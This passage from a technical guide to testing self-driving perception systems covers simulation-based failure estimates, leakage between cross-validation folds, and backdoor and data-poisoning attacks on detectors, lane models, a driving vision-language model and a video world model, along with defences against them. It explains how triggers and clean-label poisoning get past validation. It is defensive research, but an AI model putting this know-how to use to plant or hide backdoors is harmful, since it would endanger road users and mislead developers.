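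Suppose a vehicle meets a certain hazard once in 100,000 drives, and the simulator includes it in one run in 10. Each hazardous run has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. If 30 of 10,000 runs fail, all with the hazard present, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 3 failures in 10 million drives. Simulating the hazard at its natural frequency would take about 100 million runs to produce 30 failures. The 95 per cent interval for random variation in the runs is about 2 to 4.3 failures in 10 million drives.

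This precision depends on assumptions that cannot be tested in the simulator. The table shows what the correct answer would be for the same 30 simulated failures if one of those assumptions were wrong.

| Wrong assumption | Correct rate per 10 million drives |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The hazard really occurs once in 20,000 drives | 15 |
| The detector fails three times as often with real pedestrians as with simulated ones | 9 |
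| Half of the simulated pedestrians run, but only a tenth of real ones do | 1.1 |

In the last row, 27 of the 30 failures involve someone running. Those 27 failures should each have a weight of 0.00002, and the other three should each have 0.00018. The tester therefore needs realistic frequencies for the hazard's details as well as for the hazard itself.

The natural frequency is often the largest source of uncertainty. If the figure of one in 100,000 comes from three sightings in 300,000 drives, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from one in 485,000 to one in 34,000. That uncertainty alone gives the estimate a range of 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10 million drives, and running the simulator for longer would not narrow it.

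The estimate also covers only failures that involve the hazard. The roughly 9,000 ordinary runs each have a weight of about 1.1, so a single failure among them would raise the overall estimate to about one in 9,000 drives. Seeing no failures among them would rule out only rates above about one in 3,000.

### Testing a detector on real and simulated copies

The best evidence about a simulator comes from running a detector on a real scene and on a simulated copy of it. Li and colleagues did this with 17 reconstructed scenes and the detectors inside two driving models, UniAD and VAD. They rendered each scene from the recorded path and from 3 metres to the side. They also measured realism with FID, a statistical distance between sets of images that is lower when the rendered images are more like real ones.

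| Images | FID | UniAD mAP | VAD mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| AETHER, recorded path | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| AETHER, 3 metres to the side | 25.5 | 0.242 | 0.149 |
| OmniRe, recorded path | 47.2 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| NeuroNCAP, recorded path | 40.4 | 0.125 | 0.056 |

UniAD scored 30 per cent lower on AETHER's rendered images of the recorded path than on the original recording, although the scene was the same. The realism of the images did not reliably predict UniAD's score. OmniRe's images were less realistic than NeuroNCAP's as measured by FID, but UniAD scored more than twice as high on them.

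AETHER also marks each moment of a simulated drive as trusted or untrusted. A moment is trusted if the car faces within 10 degrees of the recorded direction and is close enough to the recorded path for the detector to keep a set share of its accuracy. But a trusted moment can still be a poor copy of reality, because that share is measured against the detector's accuracy on rendered images from the recorded path. At 3 metres to the side of that path, UniAD kept 91 per cent of its accuracy on those rendered images but only 64 per cent of its accuracy on real images.

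A detector may miss different objects in simulation than in real recordings, so a simulator that makes detection harder does not necessarily give a cautious test. For example, a detector could miss 20 of 200 pedestrians in the real recordings and 20 in the simulated copies, with only five missed in both. The miss rates would match, but the simulation would have reproduced only a quarter of the real misses. Testers should therefore compare the results object by object. *DrivIng* (2026) supports such comparisons with a dataset of real drives and a digital twin (a computer model) of the route.

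Experiments that train detectors on simulated data help identify the data's faults. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a detector trained in simulation did much worse on real nuScenes images, mainly because the sensor data looked different. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) identified specific faults in simulated data for roadside LiDAR. The simulated scenes had no walking pedestrians, their objects were too small and sparse, and each frame had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test frames. Correcting the data improved the score more than any change to the detector.

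Results can be much better when developers generate images for a particular place. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained without real images from the target region reached 93.18 per cent of the mAP of one trained on real images from there. This shows that a detector can learn most of what it needs for a new region from synthetic images, but not that it would fail on the same pedestrians in simulated and real scenes.

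### The same scenario in different simulators

Many developers have no real-world version of their dangerous scenes, so they can only compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took 229 scenarios that were unsafe in one industrial simulator, PreScan, and ran them in another, Pro-SiVIC. Only 78 (34.1 per cent) were still unsafe.

Ali's doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, reports an even larger divergence. On 32,580 roads with the same geometry in both simulators, the car stayed in its lane on 61 per cent in BeamNG and 98 per cent in Udacity. But the drivers also differed. BeamNG used a rule-based program that knew the whole road, while Udacity used a neural network that steered by camera. The two tests may also have used different limits for leaving the lane. The results show that pass and fail labels do not carry over to a new test set-up,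 but they do not show how much of the gap is due to the simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one, without changing the driving software between them. The results matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for the planner FrenetiX. Most scenarios were safe in both simulators, so many results would match by chance. The paper's error rates imply that about 78 and 67 per cent would have matched if each simulator had kept its failure rate but their results had been unrelated. Only 1.7 per cent of scenarios failed in both simulators, and fewer than one in ten of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles in place of LiDAR perception, so it could not reproduce failures that began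 with a missed detection.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a program to predict in which scenarios the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only for the others. This found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same amount of time. However, when the team took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 per cent of the FrenetiX ones failed. The method finds failures quickly, but a pass from it is weak evidence of safety.

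*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends repeating every failure in a second simulator. This filters out many errors specific to one simulator, but it can discard real failures that the second is too crude to reproduce. It is safer to use the second simulator to decide which failures to test first on a track. Two simulators can also share a fault, such as making pedestrians too easy to see.

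### Keeping variants in the same fold as their source

Developers also add synthetic scenes to the training data. Cheng and colleagues, for example, had fewer than five clips of trucks carrying large trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole vehicle. They tuned M4World on these clips, generated 500 new ten-second clips, and added them to 50,000 real ones. The detector's recall on 99 annotated boxes of tree-hauling trucks rose from 1.0 to 69.7 per cent, while its mAP on the regular test set barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8 per cent.

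The improvement is large, but the 99 boxes probably show only a few trucks. Unless the team separated the clips used to tune the generator from the test clips, the synthetic training data would also have shown the detector what the test trucks looked like. The detector might then do much worse on a tree-hauling truck it had never seen.

To prevent this kind of leakage in cross-validation, every variant of a scene must stay in the same fold as its source. Suppose the developers in the running example make 50 variants of each of the 12 night scenes and split all 600 at random into five folds. For each test variant, the training set will contain on average 39 of the 49 other variants from the same drive. If a variant combines two recordings, such as a pedestrian from one drive and a street from another, both drives and all their variants belong in one fold.

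The rule also applies to the generator. A world model tuned on all 12 scenes can reproduce parts of any of them in a clip that seems new. The developers should therefore tune a separate copy for each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training drives. If this is impractical, they should at least keep the final test set out of the generator's training data. If they buy a world model, they may not be able to check what it was trained on or whether someone poisoned it.

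The 600 variants, like extra frames, add no new drives. So even if the detector passes all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate in new night scenes stays at 22 per cent. The developers should report the synthetic results in a separate row, with the number of source drives next to the number of variants.

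## Testing models trained on poisoned data

The tests described so far depend on the recordings and their labels being correct. If an attacker has poisoned some of them, a model can score well in cross-validation and still fail whenever the attacker chooses. To measure how vulnerable their training is, developers have to poison a copy of their own data.

### Four kinds of poisoning

Poisoning that lowers general accuracy is the easiest kind to notice. Ordinary validation will usually show the damage, provided the test labels are correct.

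Poisoning that targets specific cases is harder to spot. An attacker might add night scenes in which pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles have no bounding box, so that the detector learns to ignore such pedestrians. But the same situation occurs in correctly labelled drives, so a tester who reports results for it separately has a chance of noticing the problem.

A tester has almost no chance of exposing a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by adding the trigger to some training scenes and changing the labels to match the intended error, for instance by deleting the bounding box around every car that carries the trigger.

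A clean-label backdoor attack doesn't need false labels. Suppose an attacker attaches an object to some cars in the training scenes. Annotators correctly label them as cars, and the detector learns to treat the object as strong evidence of a car. If a pedestrian later carries the object, the detector may report a car instead of a pedestrian. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

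### How poisoned data could get in

An attacker's options depend on where they can reach the data.

| Route | What the attacker could change | Poisoning this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Recordings and labels, before release or in a modified copy | All four kinds |
| Data supplier | The recordings and labels it delivers | All four kinds |
| Labelling company | Labels only | All except clean-label, but a backdoor needs a trigger that is already in the recordings |
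| Fleet uploads | Recordings, and labels if drivers supply them | Mainly clean-label backdoors if the developers label the data themselves |
| Staged scene on a public road | Only what the sensors record | Mainly clean-label backdoors |

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers often use public datasets, collect recordings from car users or pay another company to train their models. In *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters part of an existing dataset, including its labels, and releases the result. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) considers false labels unrealistic where people or programs review the annotations. Its attacker only has to place an object where a data-collection vehicle will drive past. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model also risk starting with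 one that already contains a backdoor.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a production vehicle's perception model. The attacks described below are all experiments in which researchers poisoned their own copies of public data. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a backdoor causes no errors until it is triggered, and a single triggered error would look like an ordinary missed detection.

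### Why cross-validation misses a backdoor

Suppose an attacker controls 20 of the 1,000 drives in the running example. Each of the 20 shows one pedestrian with the trigger, and the attacker has deleted that pedestrian's box. If the developers divide the drives into five folds at random, each model trains on about 16 of the poisoned drives and is tested on the other four or so. All five models can therefore learn the backdoor.

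The test then gives these models a better score for having learned the backdoor. When a model ignores a pedestrian with the trigger, its output matches the attacker's label, so the tester records no miss. Over the five folds, models with a perfectly working backdoor would get no misses and no false alarms on these 20 people, while an unpoisoned detector that found all 20 would get 20 false alarms.

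If the poisoned drives all come from one supplier and the developers split the data by supplier, one fold will hold all 20. The model tested on that fold has not learned the backdoor, so it reports the 20 pedestrians, and these detections are counted as false alarms. Someone who looked at the images would see real people. The other four models have learned the backdoor, but their test folds contain no trigger, so the backdoor does not affect their scores.

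A clean-label backdoor would not produce even these false alarms. The poisoned test scenes show cars with the trigger, correctly labeled "car", and the models classify them as cars. The backdoor causes harm only when a pedestrian appears with the trigger, and no test scene shows this.

Good scores on clean data are no evidence against a backdoor. *BadFusion*, a 2024 study by Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, planted backdoors in three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. Two of the poisoned detectors scored slightly higher on clean data than their unpoisoned versions, with mAP rising from 94.8 to 95.1 and from 94.4 to 95.7. The third fell from 93.8 to 88.7. Developers could notice a drop of five points, but only if they had an unpoisoned model to compare with. If all their data came from the same poisoned source, they would take 88.7 to be the detector's normal score.

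### A controlled poisoning test

To measure a backdoor, the tester has to know the trigger, and the simplest way to know it is to plant one.

1. Fix the threat model, which states what the attacker can change, how many examples they control, what they know about the model and which error they want.
2. Set aside test drives from places that appear nowhere in the training data. Make one copy with the trigger in the scene and another with a similar but harmless object. Keep the correct labels in all three versions.
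3. Poison copies of the training set at several rates, such as 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent, and keep one copy clean.
4. Train a detector on each copy with at least three random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the training examples.
5. Run every detector on all three versions of the test drives. Report clean accuracy, attack success and false activations for each poisoning rate, and show how far the seeds differ.

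Training on four datasets with three seeds each takes 12 runs. Five-fold cross-validation would raise that to 60, so a single well-chosen split may be a better use of computing time. The poisoned copies also have to be kept separate from the production data.

The unpoisoned detector is essential because a trigger can cause errors without any backdoor. An object that covers part of a pedestrian makes that person harder to detect for any model. Suppose the test drives show 200 pedestrians, and the testers follow what happens to those that each detector finds when there is no trigger:

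| Detector | Found without the trigger | Of these, lost with the trigger | Of these, lost with a look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 192 | 24 (12.5%) | 10 (5.2%) |
| Poisoned | 190 | 152 (80%) | 19 (10%) |

The attack success rate is 80 per cent, but poisoning accounts for only 67.5 percentage points of it. Poisoning also roughly doubled the rate of false activations, shown in the last column. A high rate is bad for the public because harmless objects can set off the error. It also makes the backdoor easier to find, because such objects may turn up in ordinary test drives.

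An attack's success rate does not always rise with the poisoning rate. In BadFusion, raising the poisoning rate from 15 to 20 per cent lowered one trigger's success rate from 95.3 to 91.5 per cent but raised a larger trigger's from 62.4 to 84.0 per cent. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that more poison can make the trigger less consistent across examples. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the drop, and testers can separate the two effects only by repeating the training.

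A controlled test measures how easily a model learns a particular backdoor under a given training procedure, but it can't show whether the production model already contains one. A low success rate also applies only to the triggers tested, and a real attacker may have found a more effective one.

### Digital and physical triggers

Researchers can add a trigger by digitally editing a recording or by placing a real object in front of the sensors. Digital triggers are easy enough to add that researchers can test many poisoning rates. But the edited recordings may contain sensor readings that no real object would produce, so a backdoor that works on them may fail on the road.

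In the first study of backdoors in LiDAR detection, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 14 per cent of the training frames for a detector called PIXOR so that it would miss cars carrying a trigger. In 100 digitally edited frames from KITTI, the detector missed up to 92 per cent of those cars. Its recall on clean data fell by 7 points in that setting. With 2 per cent of the training frames poisoned, it still missed more than half of the cars with the trigger. Two other detectors, trained with 14 per cent of frames poisoned, missed 63 and 83 per cent.

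For the physical test, the team drove a car with a LiDAR unit towards a target car, from 30 metres away to 5. They tried two trigger objects and two ways of poisoning the data, and the detector missed the target in 89 to 97 per cent of the frames. The rates may be higher than in the digital test because the target was always close and the scene contained little else. There were 130 to 187 frames for each trigger object, but they show one car on a few approaches, so there are far fewer independent examples.

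Zhang and colleagues then replaced the trigger with other everyday objects of a different shape or size, and the detector still missed the car in 65 to 76 per cent of frames. They present this as a strength of the attack, since the attacker does not need the exact object. In the controlled test, these would count as false activations. If ordinary objects on cars can activate the backdoor, testing on a large enough set of clean drives might expose it.

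BadFusion used only digital triggers. With 15 per cent of the training data poisoned through the camera images alone, its success rate was between 90.5 and 95.3 per cent on the three fusion detectors. The test used only cars that KITTI classes as easy and that the unpoisoned model detected accurately, so the errors clearly come from the attack. However, the test provides little evidence about distant or partly hidden cars.

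Chaturvedi and colleagues designed the MOBA attack to work with a physical trigger after the training data had been poisoned digitally. They poisoned 15 per cent of KITTI's training data, then tested the detectors on about 500 of their own camera and LiDAR recordings with a real trigger on a car. They also re-ran three earlier attacks, including BadFusion and those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Earlier attacks, success on physical recordings | MOBA |
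|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 43.3%, 49.7% | 93.9% |
| SECOND | 34.3%, 40.2% | 94.0% |
| PointPillars | 39.5%, 46.2% | 90.2% |
| MVX-Net (camera and LiDAR) | 63.3% | 95.9% |

The gap is large, but Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the earlier attacks the same type of trigger as MOBA, instead of their own, to make the comparison fair. The results therefore show that the earlier methods do badly with that trigger. They don't contradict the 89 to 97 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured with their own objects.

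In MOBA, removing either of the two parts of the method that match the digital trigger to real LiDAR readings reduced the attack's success on the three LiDAR-only detectors by 5 to 37 points. Lowering the poisoning rate also weakened the attack. At a rate of 5 per cent, it succeeded in 70 per cent of cases on VoxelNet and 65 per cent on MVX-Net.

The MOBA rates seem to be based on fewer cases than the 500 recordings. The success rates for triggers seen from the left, straight on and from the right are 91.67, 88.88 and 96.42 per cent, which fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28. These add up to 46 of 49, or 93.87 per cent, exactly the overall rate for VoxelNet. Several other rates in the study are also multiples of 1/49. If there were 49 cases, the 95 per cent interval for VoxelNet is about 83 to 99 per cent, and wider if many of the cases show the same car in the same place. MOBA would still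 succeed much more often than the other attacks, but the differences between the four detectors could easily be due to chance.

### Sixteen frames with correct labels

Parsons and Li tested how little of the training data an attacker needs to change. Their attack, Mirage, is a clean-label backdoor, which means it leaves the training labels unchanged. It makes a LiDAR detector classify pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They added the trigger to 16 of 3,260 KITTI training frames, a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. If a vehicle saved two frames a second, 16 frames would amount to eight seconds of driving.

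They then added the trigger digitally to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. An attempt counted as a success if the detector, PointPillars, missed the person and reported a car within 3 metres. The trigger succeeded for 63 per cent of the pedestrians and 83 per cent of the cyclists, an average of 73 per cent. An unoptimised control trigger of the same size succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts.

The detector failed to recognise the pedestrian or cyclist in 99 per cent of cases with the optimised trigger and in 100 per cent with the control. Optimising the trigger made it mistake more of these people for cars. The extra LiDAR points may be enough to hide a person even from an unpoisoned detector, but the main comparison does not include one, so it is unknown how much of the effect depends on the backdoor.

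It is also hard to tell how much the poisoning reduced clean accuracy. The poisoned detector's mAP was 6.1 points below the original model's. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this drop to the additional training, because the detector poisoned with the control trigger lost 7.7 points. But that detector was also poisoned, so separating the two causes would have required an unpoisoned detector with the same additional training.

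The 73 per cent success rate comes from one of 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger size and point density. The highest success rate was 83 per cent, but Parsons and Li chose a setting with very little poisoned data, which is reasonable for showing what a weak attacker could do. They trained with only one seed, so another run with the same 16 frames might give a noticeably different result.

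The attack was less convincing on a second detector, SECOND, even with 10 per cent of the frames poisoned and a looser definition of success. With a minimum confidence of 0.1 for counting a detected car, the optimised trigger succeeded in 47.5 per cent of cases and the control in 56.5 per cent. With a minimum of 0.5, the rates fell to 25.5 and 8.0 per cent respectively. Which trigger looks better depends on the threshold, so a developer should test with the threshold used in the vehicle.

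### Lanes, language and predicted video

Backdoors work on lane detectors as well as object detectors. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10 per cent of the training images for four lane detectors. The attacks made lane markings disappear from the output, shifted them sideways or rotated them. The average attack success rate for each detector ranged from 66 to 76 per cent on CULane, a dataset with busy city scenes, and from 81 to 95 per cent on TuSimple, a highway dataset. Accuracy on clean CULane images fell by about 1 to 3 points.

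The team also photographed real trigger objects on four closed roads by day and night. In these 100 images, the sideways shift succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the LaneATT detector, compared with 74 per cent in the digital test. The physical test also used a different type of trigger, so the 17-point drop can't be attributed solely to the move from digital to physical testing. Even if the images were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the physical success rate would run from about 47 to 67 per cent.

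Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about the scene or propose a manoeuvre in words. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor in two sizes of one such model, DriveVLM. The backdoor is meant to activate only when both the visual and the language parts of its trigger are present. Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 90 per cent on the larger. False activations averaged 0.19 per cent on the smaller model and zero on the larger.

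The poisoned models also did better than the originals on most measures of performance on clean data. One of these, BLEU-1, rose by 5.49 points. It measures how many of the words in an answer also appear in a reference answer, which makes it a poor test of safety. An answer that says "accelerate" where the reference says "brake" may match on every other word. Developers of such models need to score the proposed action as well as the wording.

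In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model. A separate module plans the vehicle's path from the model's internal representation of the future. The poisoned clips show an oncoming rider in the first four frames, followed by four original frames without the rider, so the model learns to predict that the rider will vanish. In ordinary validation on a held-out clip made the same way, this wrong prediction of an empty road would again count as correct.

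Their experiment comes closest to the full controlled test because it includes a model fine-tuned without poison, two poisoning rates and look-alikes. "Rider erased" means the rider is missing from all four predicted frames.

| Training data and test scene | Rider erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, trigger present | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, trigger present | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
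| 5% poisoned, trigger present | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, first look-alike | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, second look-alike | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

Poisoning at 5 per cent raised the rate at which both errors occur together by 73.7 percentage points. The planning module had trained only on correct paths, so testing it separately with accurate predictions of the future would not have revealed the problem. On clean data, the poisoned models produced images closer to real ones than the unpoisoned model did, and planned slightly more accurate paths.

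Shuai and colleagues correctly conclude from the look-alike results that the backdoor responds mainly to the intended rider. But a system that plans an unsafe path for a quarter to a third of similar road users is dangerous even without an attacker. The unpoisoned model's results on the look-alikes would show how many of these unsafe paths are due to the poison. The test did not simulate what the vehicle would do after planning a path, so 86.2 per cent is not a crash rate.

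### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put the seven studies in order of success, but they measured different things.

| Study | Poisoned share of training data | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14% of frames | Car missed | Up to 92% digital, 89–97% physical |
| BadFusion | 15% of samples | Car's box shrinks | 90.5–95.3% digital |
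| MOBA | 15% of samples | Car's box shrinks | 90.2–95.9% physical |
| Parsons and Li | 0.5% of frames | Person lost and car reported nearby | 73% digital |
| Liao and colleagues | 10% of images | Lane markings vanish or move as intended | 66–95% digital, 57% physical |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5–10% of samples | Model gives the attacker's answer | 87–90% digital |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% of video clips | Rider missing from all predicted frames | 92.5% digital |

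An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. On the fusion detector MVX-Net, MOBA succeeded in 95.9 per cent of cases when the aim was to shrink the car's box and in 58.3 per cent when the aim was to make the car disappear. Making the car disappear could be more dangerous despite the lower success rate, because the planner still receives a sign of an object when the box is only smaller.

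The poisoning rates are not directly comparable either. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues, a poisoned frame can contain several cars with the trigger, while in Mirage it contains one. Fifteen per cent of the 3,712 KITTI frames used for BadFusion and MOBA is about 557 frames, roughly 35 times as many as Mirage needed. But Mirage's attacker optimised the trigger on a substitute detector, and the attacker in the lane study knew the victim's model and had its training data. A fair ranking of the attacks would have to hold constant what the attacker knows and can do.

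Most of the rates are also measured per frame or image, but a vehicle records many frames of an object as it approaches. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 57 per cent of frames, and the pedestrian is in view for six frames. The detector would miss the pedestrian in all six only 3 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, but 57 per cent of the time if it always missed the same pedestrians. For an attack that succeeds in 94 per cent of frames, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all six would be between 69 and 94 per cent. Developers should therefore count whole encounters, and record whether the detector reported the person early enough for the vehicle to stop.

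## Finding and limiting poisoned data

A controlled poisoning test shows how easily a detector learns a planted backdoor. The developers also need to know whether someone has already poisoned their 1,000 drives and, if so, how to limit the damage. Individual predictions from cross-validation can expose bad labels, although the cross-validation scores do not reveal a backdoor.

### Using the folds to check labels

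A model that has trained on a wrong label may simply repeat it. In cross-validation, every example gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it, and Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use these predictions to find suspect labels:

1. For each example, record the probability that the model gives to every class.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
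3. Among the classes that reach their threshold for an example, pick the most probable. If it differs from the label, flag the example.
4. Inspect the flagged examples, or remove them and retrain.

Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.9 for cars and 0.7 for pedestrians. An object labelled "car" with a pedestrian probability of 0.75 is flagged. An object labelled "pedestrian" with a car probability of 0.8 is not, because the model is usually more confident than that about cars. If the second label is wrong, the method misses the error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists this as one of two ways the method fails. In the other, the wrong class's probability exceeds its average, so the method misjudges what the label should have been.

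Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class of the object. Careless mistakes roughly fit this assumption. A model cannot learn from the images which pedestrians an annotator will mislabel, so its predictions tend to differ from the wrong labels. Backdoor poison violates the assumption because the label is wrong exactly where the trigger is visible. With random cross-validation folds, the models learn to associate the trigger with the false label, so their predictions match the false labels.

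Unintentional annotation errors can also be systematic. A LiDAR unit scans different parts of a scene at slightly different times, so a fast car moves during a single scan. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that this put boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in datasets including Argoverse 2. A model trained on four folds would probably learn the same shift and fail to flag the errors in the fifth.

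Confident learning may find only a minority of wrong labels, even when they are ordinary mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 scanned pages and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent. Confident learning put the error rate between 2.0 and 6.0 per cent, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 23.5 to 38.4 per cent of the wrong labels, but roughly half or more of the flags were false alarms.

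### Boxes that are missing

Confident learning compares a label with a prediction, but an attacker who deletes a pedestrian's box leaves no label to compare, so developers have to look at detections that match no labeled box.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding real labelling errors in KITTI. They had annotators label the dataset again, which raised the number of objects from 39,597 to 63,348, partly because the new labels cover areas that the original annotators had left out on purpose. The simplest method, which takes detections with no matching box and reviews the most confident first, worked best. At its best setting it found 62 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of its proposals were real errors. ObjectLab, a tool built for the purpose, found 34 per cent, and 41 per cent of its proposals were correct.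 Such tools had done better in earlier studies with artificial errors, so a defence that finds crudely planted poison may do worse against a real attack.

The simple ranking used Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that the team had not tuned to KITTI's labels. An outside model like this helps detect poisoning because it cannot have learned a supplier's false labels. Vision-language models can serve the same purpose, and *AutoVDC* (2025) used one to identify 39 genuine errors in KITTI's test labels. However, the outside model may also be poisoned.

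*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic checks could overlook up to 44 per cent of missing or badly placed pedestrian boxes, and up to 66 per cent when the count included very small figures. But developers can discover an attack without finding every deleted box. If a check had only a one in three chance of finding each of the 20 deleted boxes, independently, it would miss all of them 0.03 per cent of the time. The reviewers must then notice that the people they found all carry the same object. If they only restore those boxes, the poison they did not find stays in the training set.

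### Leaving out one supplier at a time

Suppose five suppliers each delivered 200 of the 1,000 drives, and all 20 poisoned drives came from one of them. If each supplier's drives form one fold, the model used to check the poisoned supplier's drives is trained only on the other four suppliers' drives. It has therefore not learned the backdoor and should detect most of the 20 people whose boxes the attacker deleted.

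Reviewers have to look at the images to identify which supplier's data is poisoned, because counting disagreements between the detector and the labels is not enough. Each supplier's drives show about 10,000 pedestrians. If the detector finds 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of its detections match a labelled box, about 500 detections match nothing. In the poisoned data, only 20 of those come from the poison, and differences in cities and cameras can easily change the total by more than that. In the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues, the quickest check, in which 11 people say whether a box shows a pedestrian, took 38 seconds of work per box. At that speed, checking 500 boxes takes about five hours, and checking all five suppliers takes about 26. The quickest check also introduced several hundred new label errors, so reviewers should take more care before they change any labels.

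Leaving out one supplier at a time fails if two suppliers' data contain the same poison, because the model used to check one supplier's data was trained on the other's. The developers can leave out two suppliers at a time, which takes ten training runs for five suppliers and 45 for ten. If all the suppliers sent their images to the same labelling company, leaving out any combination of suppliers won't help, and the developers have to group the data by labelling company instead.

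Clean-label poison defeats all these comparisons. The labels are correct, so a model that never saw the poison agrees with them.

| Poison | Random folds | One supplier left out | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered wrong labels | Finds some | Finds some | Finds some |
| Backdoor with false labels, one supplier | Mostly misses it | Can find it | Can find it |
| The same backdoor, two suppliers | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it | Can find it |
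| Clean-label backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Leaving a supplier's data out of training can also make correct labels for rare scenes look suspicious. If one supplier recorded all 12 scenes of pedestrians stepping out at night, the model used to check its labels will have trained on no such scenes and may miss all 12 pedestrians.

### Records, filters and repairs

Provenance records are meant to prevent tampering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes cryptographic protection for the training data, the training software, the finished model and the test set. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a supplier signs the hash of each recorded drive, the developers can check that nobody has changed the recording since. The signature does not show that the supplier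 was honest, or that nobody staged the scene on the street. Good records also make the clean-up easier. Methods such as *UTrace* (2024) trace a wrong prediction back to the training examples behind it, and the records then show what else came from the same source.

Outlier filters look for examples that differ from the rest, usually in the features a model has computed from them, so they rely on the poison standing out. *ASSET* (2023) reports that poison stands out less when developers fine-tune a pre-trained model than when they train one from scratch.

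Developers can also train with and without a batch of data and reject the batch if it lowers the score on a trusted validation set. This works against poison that harms general accuracy, but *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that many attacks leave the validation score unchanged. The rule can also reject valuable data. A batch that helped the detector find all 12 night pedestrians would barely change the overall miss rate, so random variation between training runs could hide the benefit. The trusted set therefore needs night scenes that are scored separately.

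*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) uses a small trusted dataset to learn from several suppliers. The method worked in its experiments even when more than half of the data was corrupted. The trusted dataset would help less against a backdoor, because a poisoned supplier's data can look normal wherever the trigger is absent.

Other defences inspect the trained model. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces the same wrong answer on many clean images. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), researchers have tested such inspections mainly on backdoors with a fixed, predefined trigger. The search is also wider for a detector, because the wrong answer might be a missing box, a shifted box or a different class anywhere in the scene.

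The last option is to retrain the model on trusted data and hope that it forgets the backdoor. If no trusted scene contains the trigger, the new data does not directly contradict what the model learned about it. The model may also forget things it should keep, such as how to handle night step-outs, because a trusted set of 100 drives picked at random would contain only about one.

### How well the defences hold up

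Most of these defences have good results in the papers that introduced them. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examines the evaluations in 183 papers on backdoor defences. Some 73 per cent of the papers relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images of digits and everyday objects respectively. Only 58 per cent considered an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and about 5 per cent reported how long the defence took to run.

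The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 15 defences against five attacks. The table shows average results across attacks and model types for three of the defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Defence | Approach | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success, 0.5% of images poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Removes outliers | 69.1% | 41.4% | 95.3% |
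| Meta-Sift | Selects data that looks clean | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| NAD | Retrains with trusted data | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |

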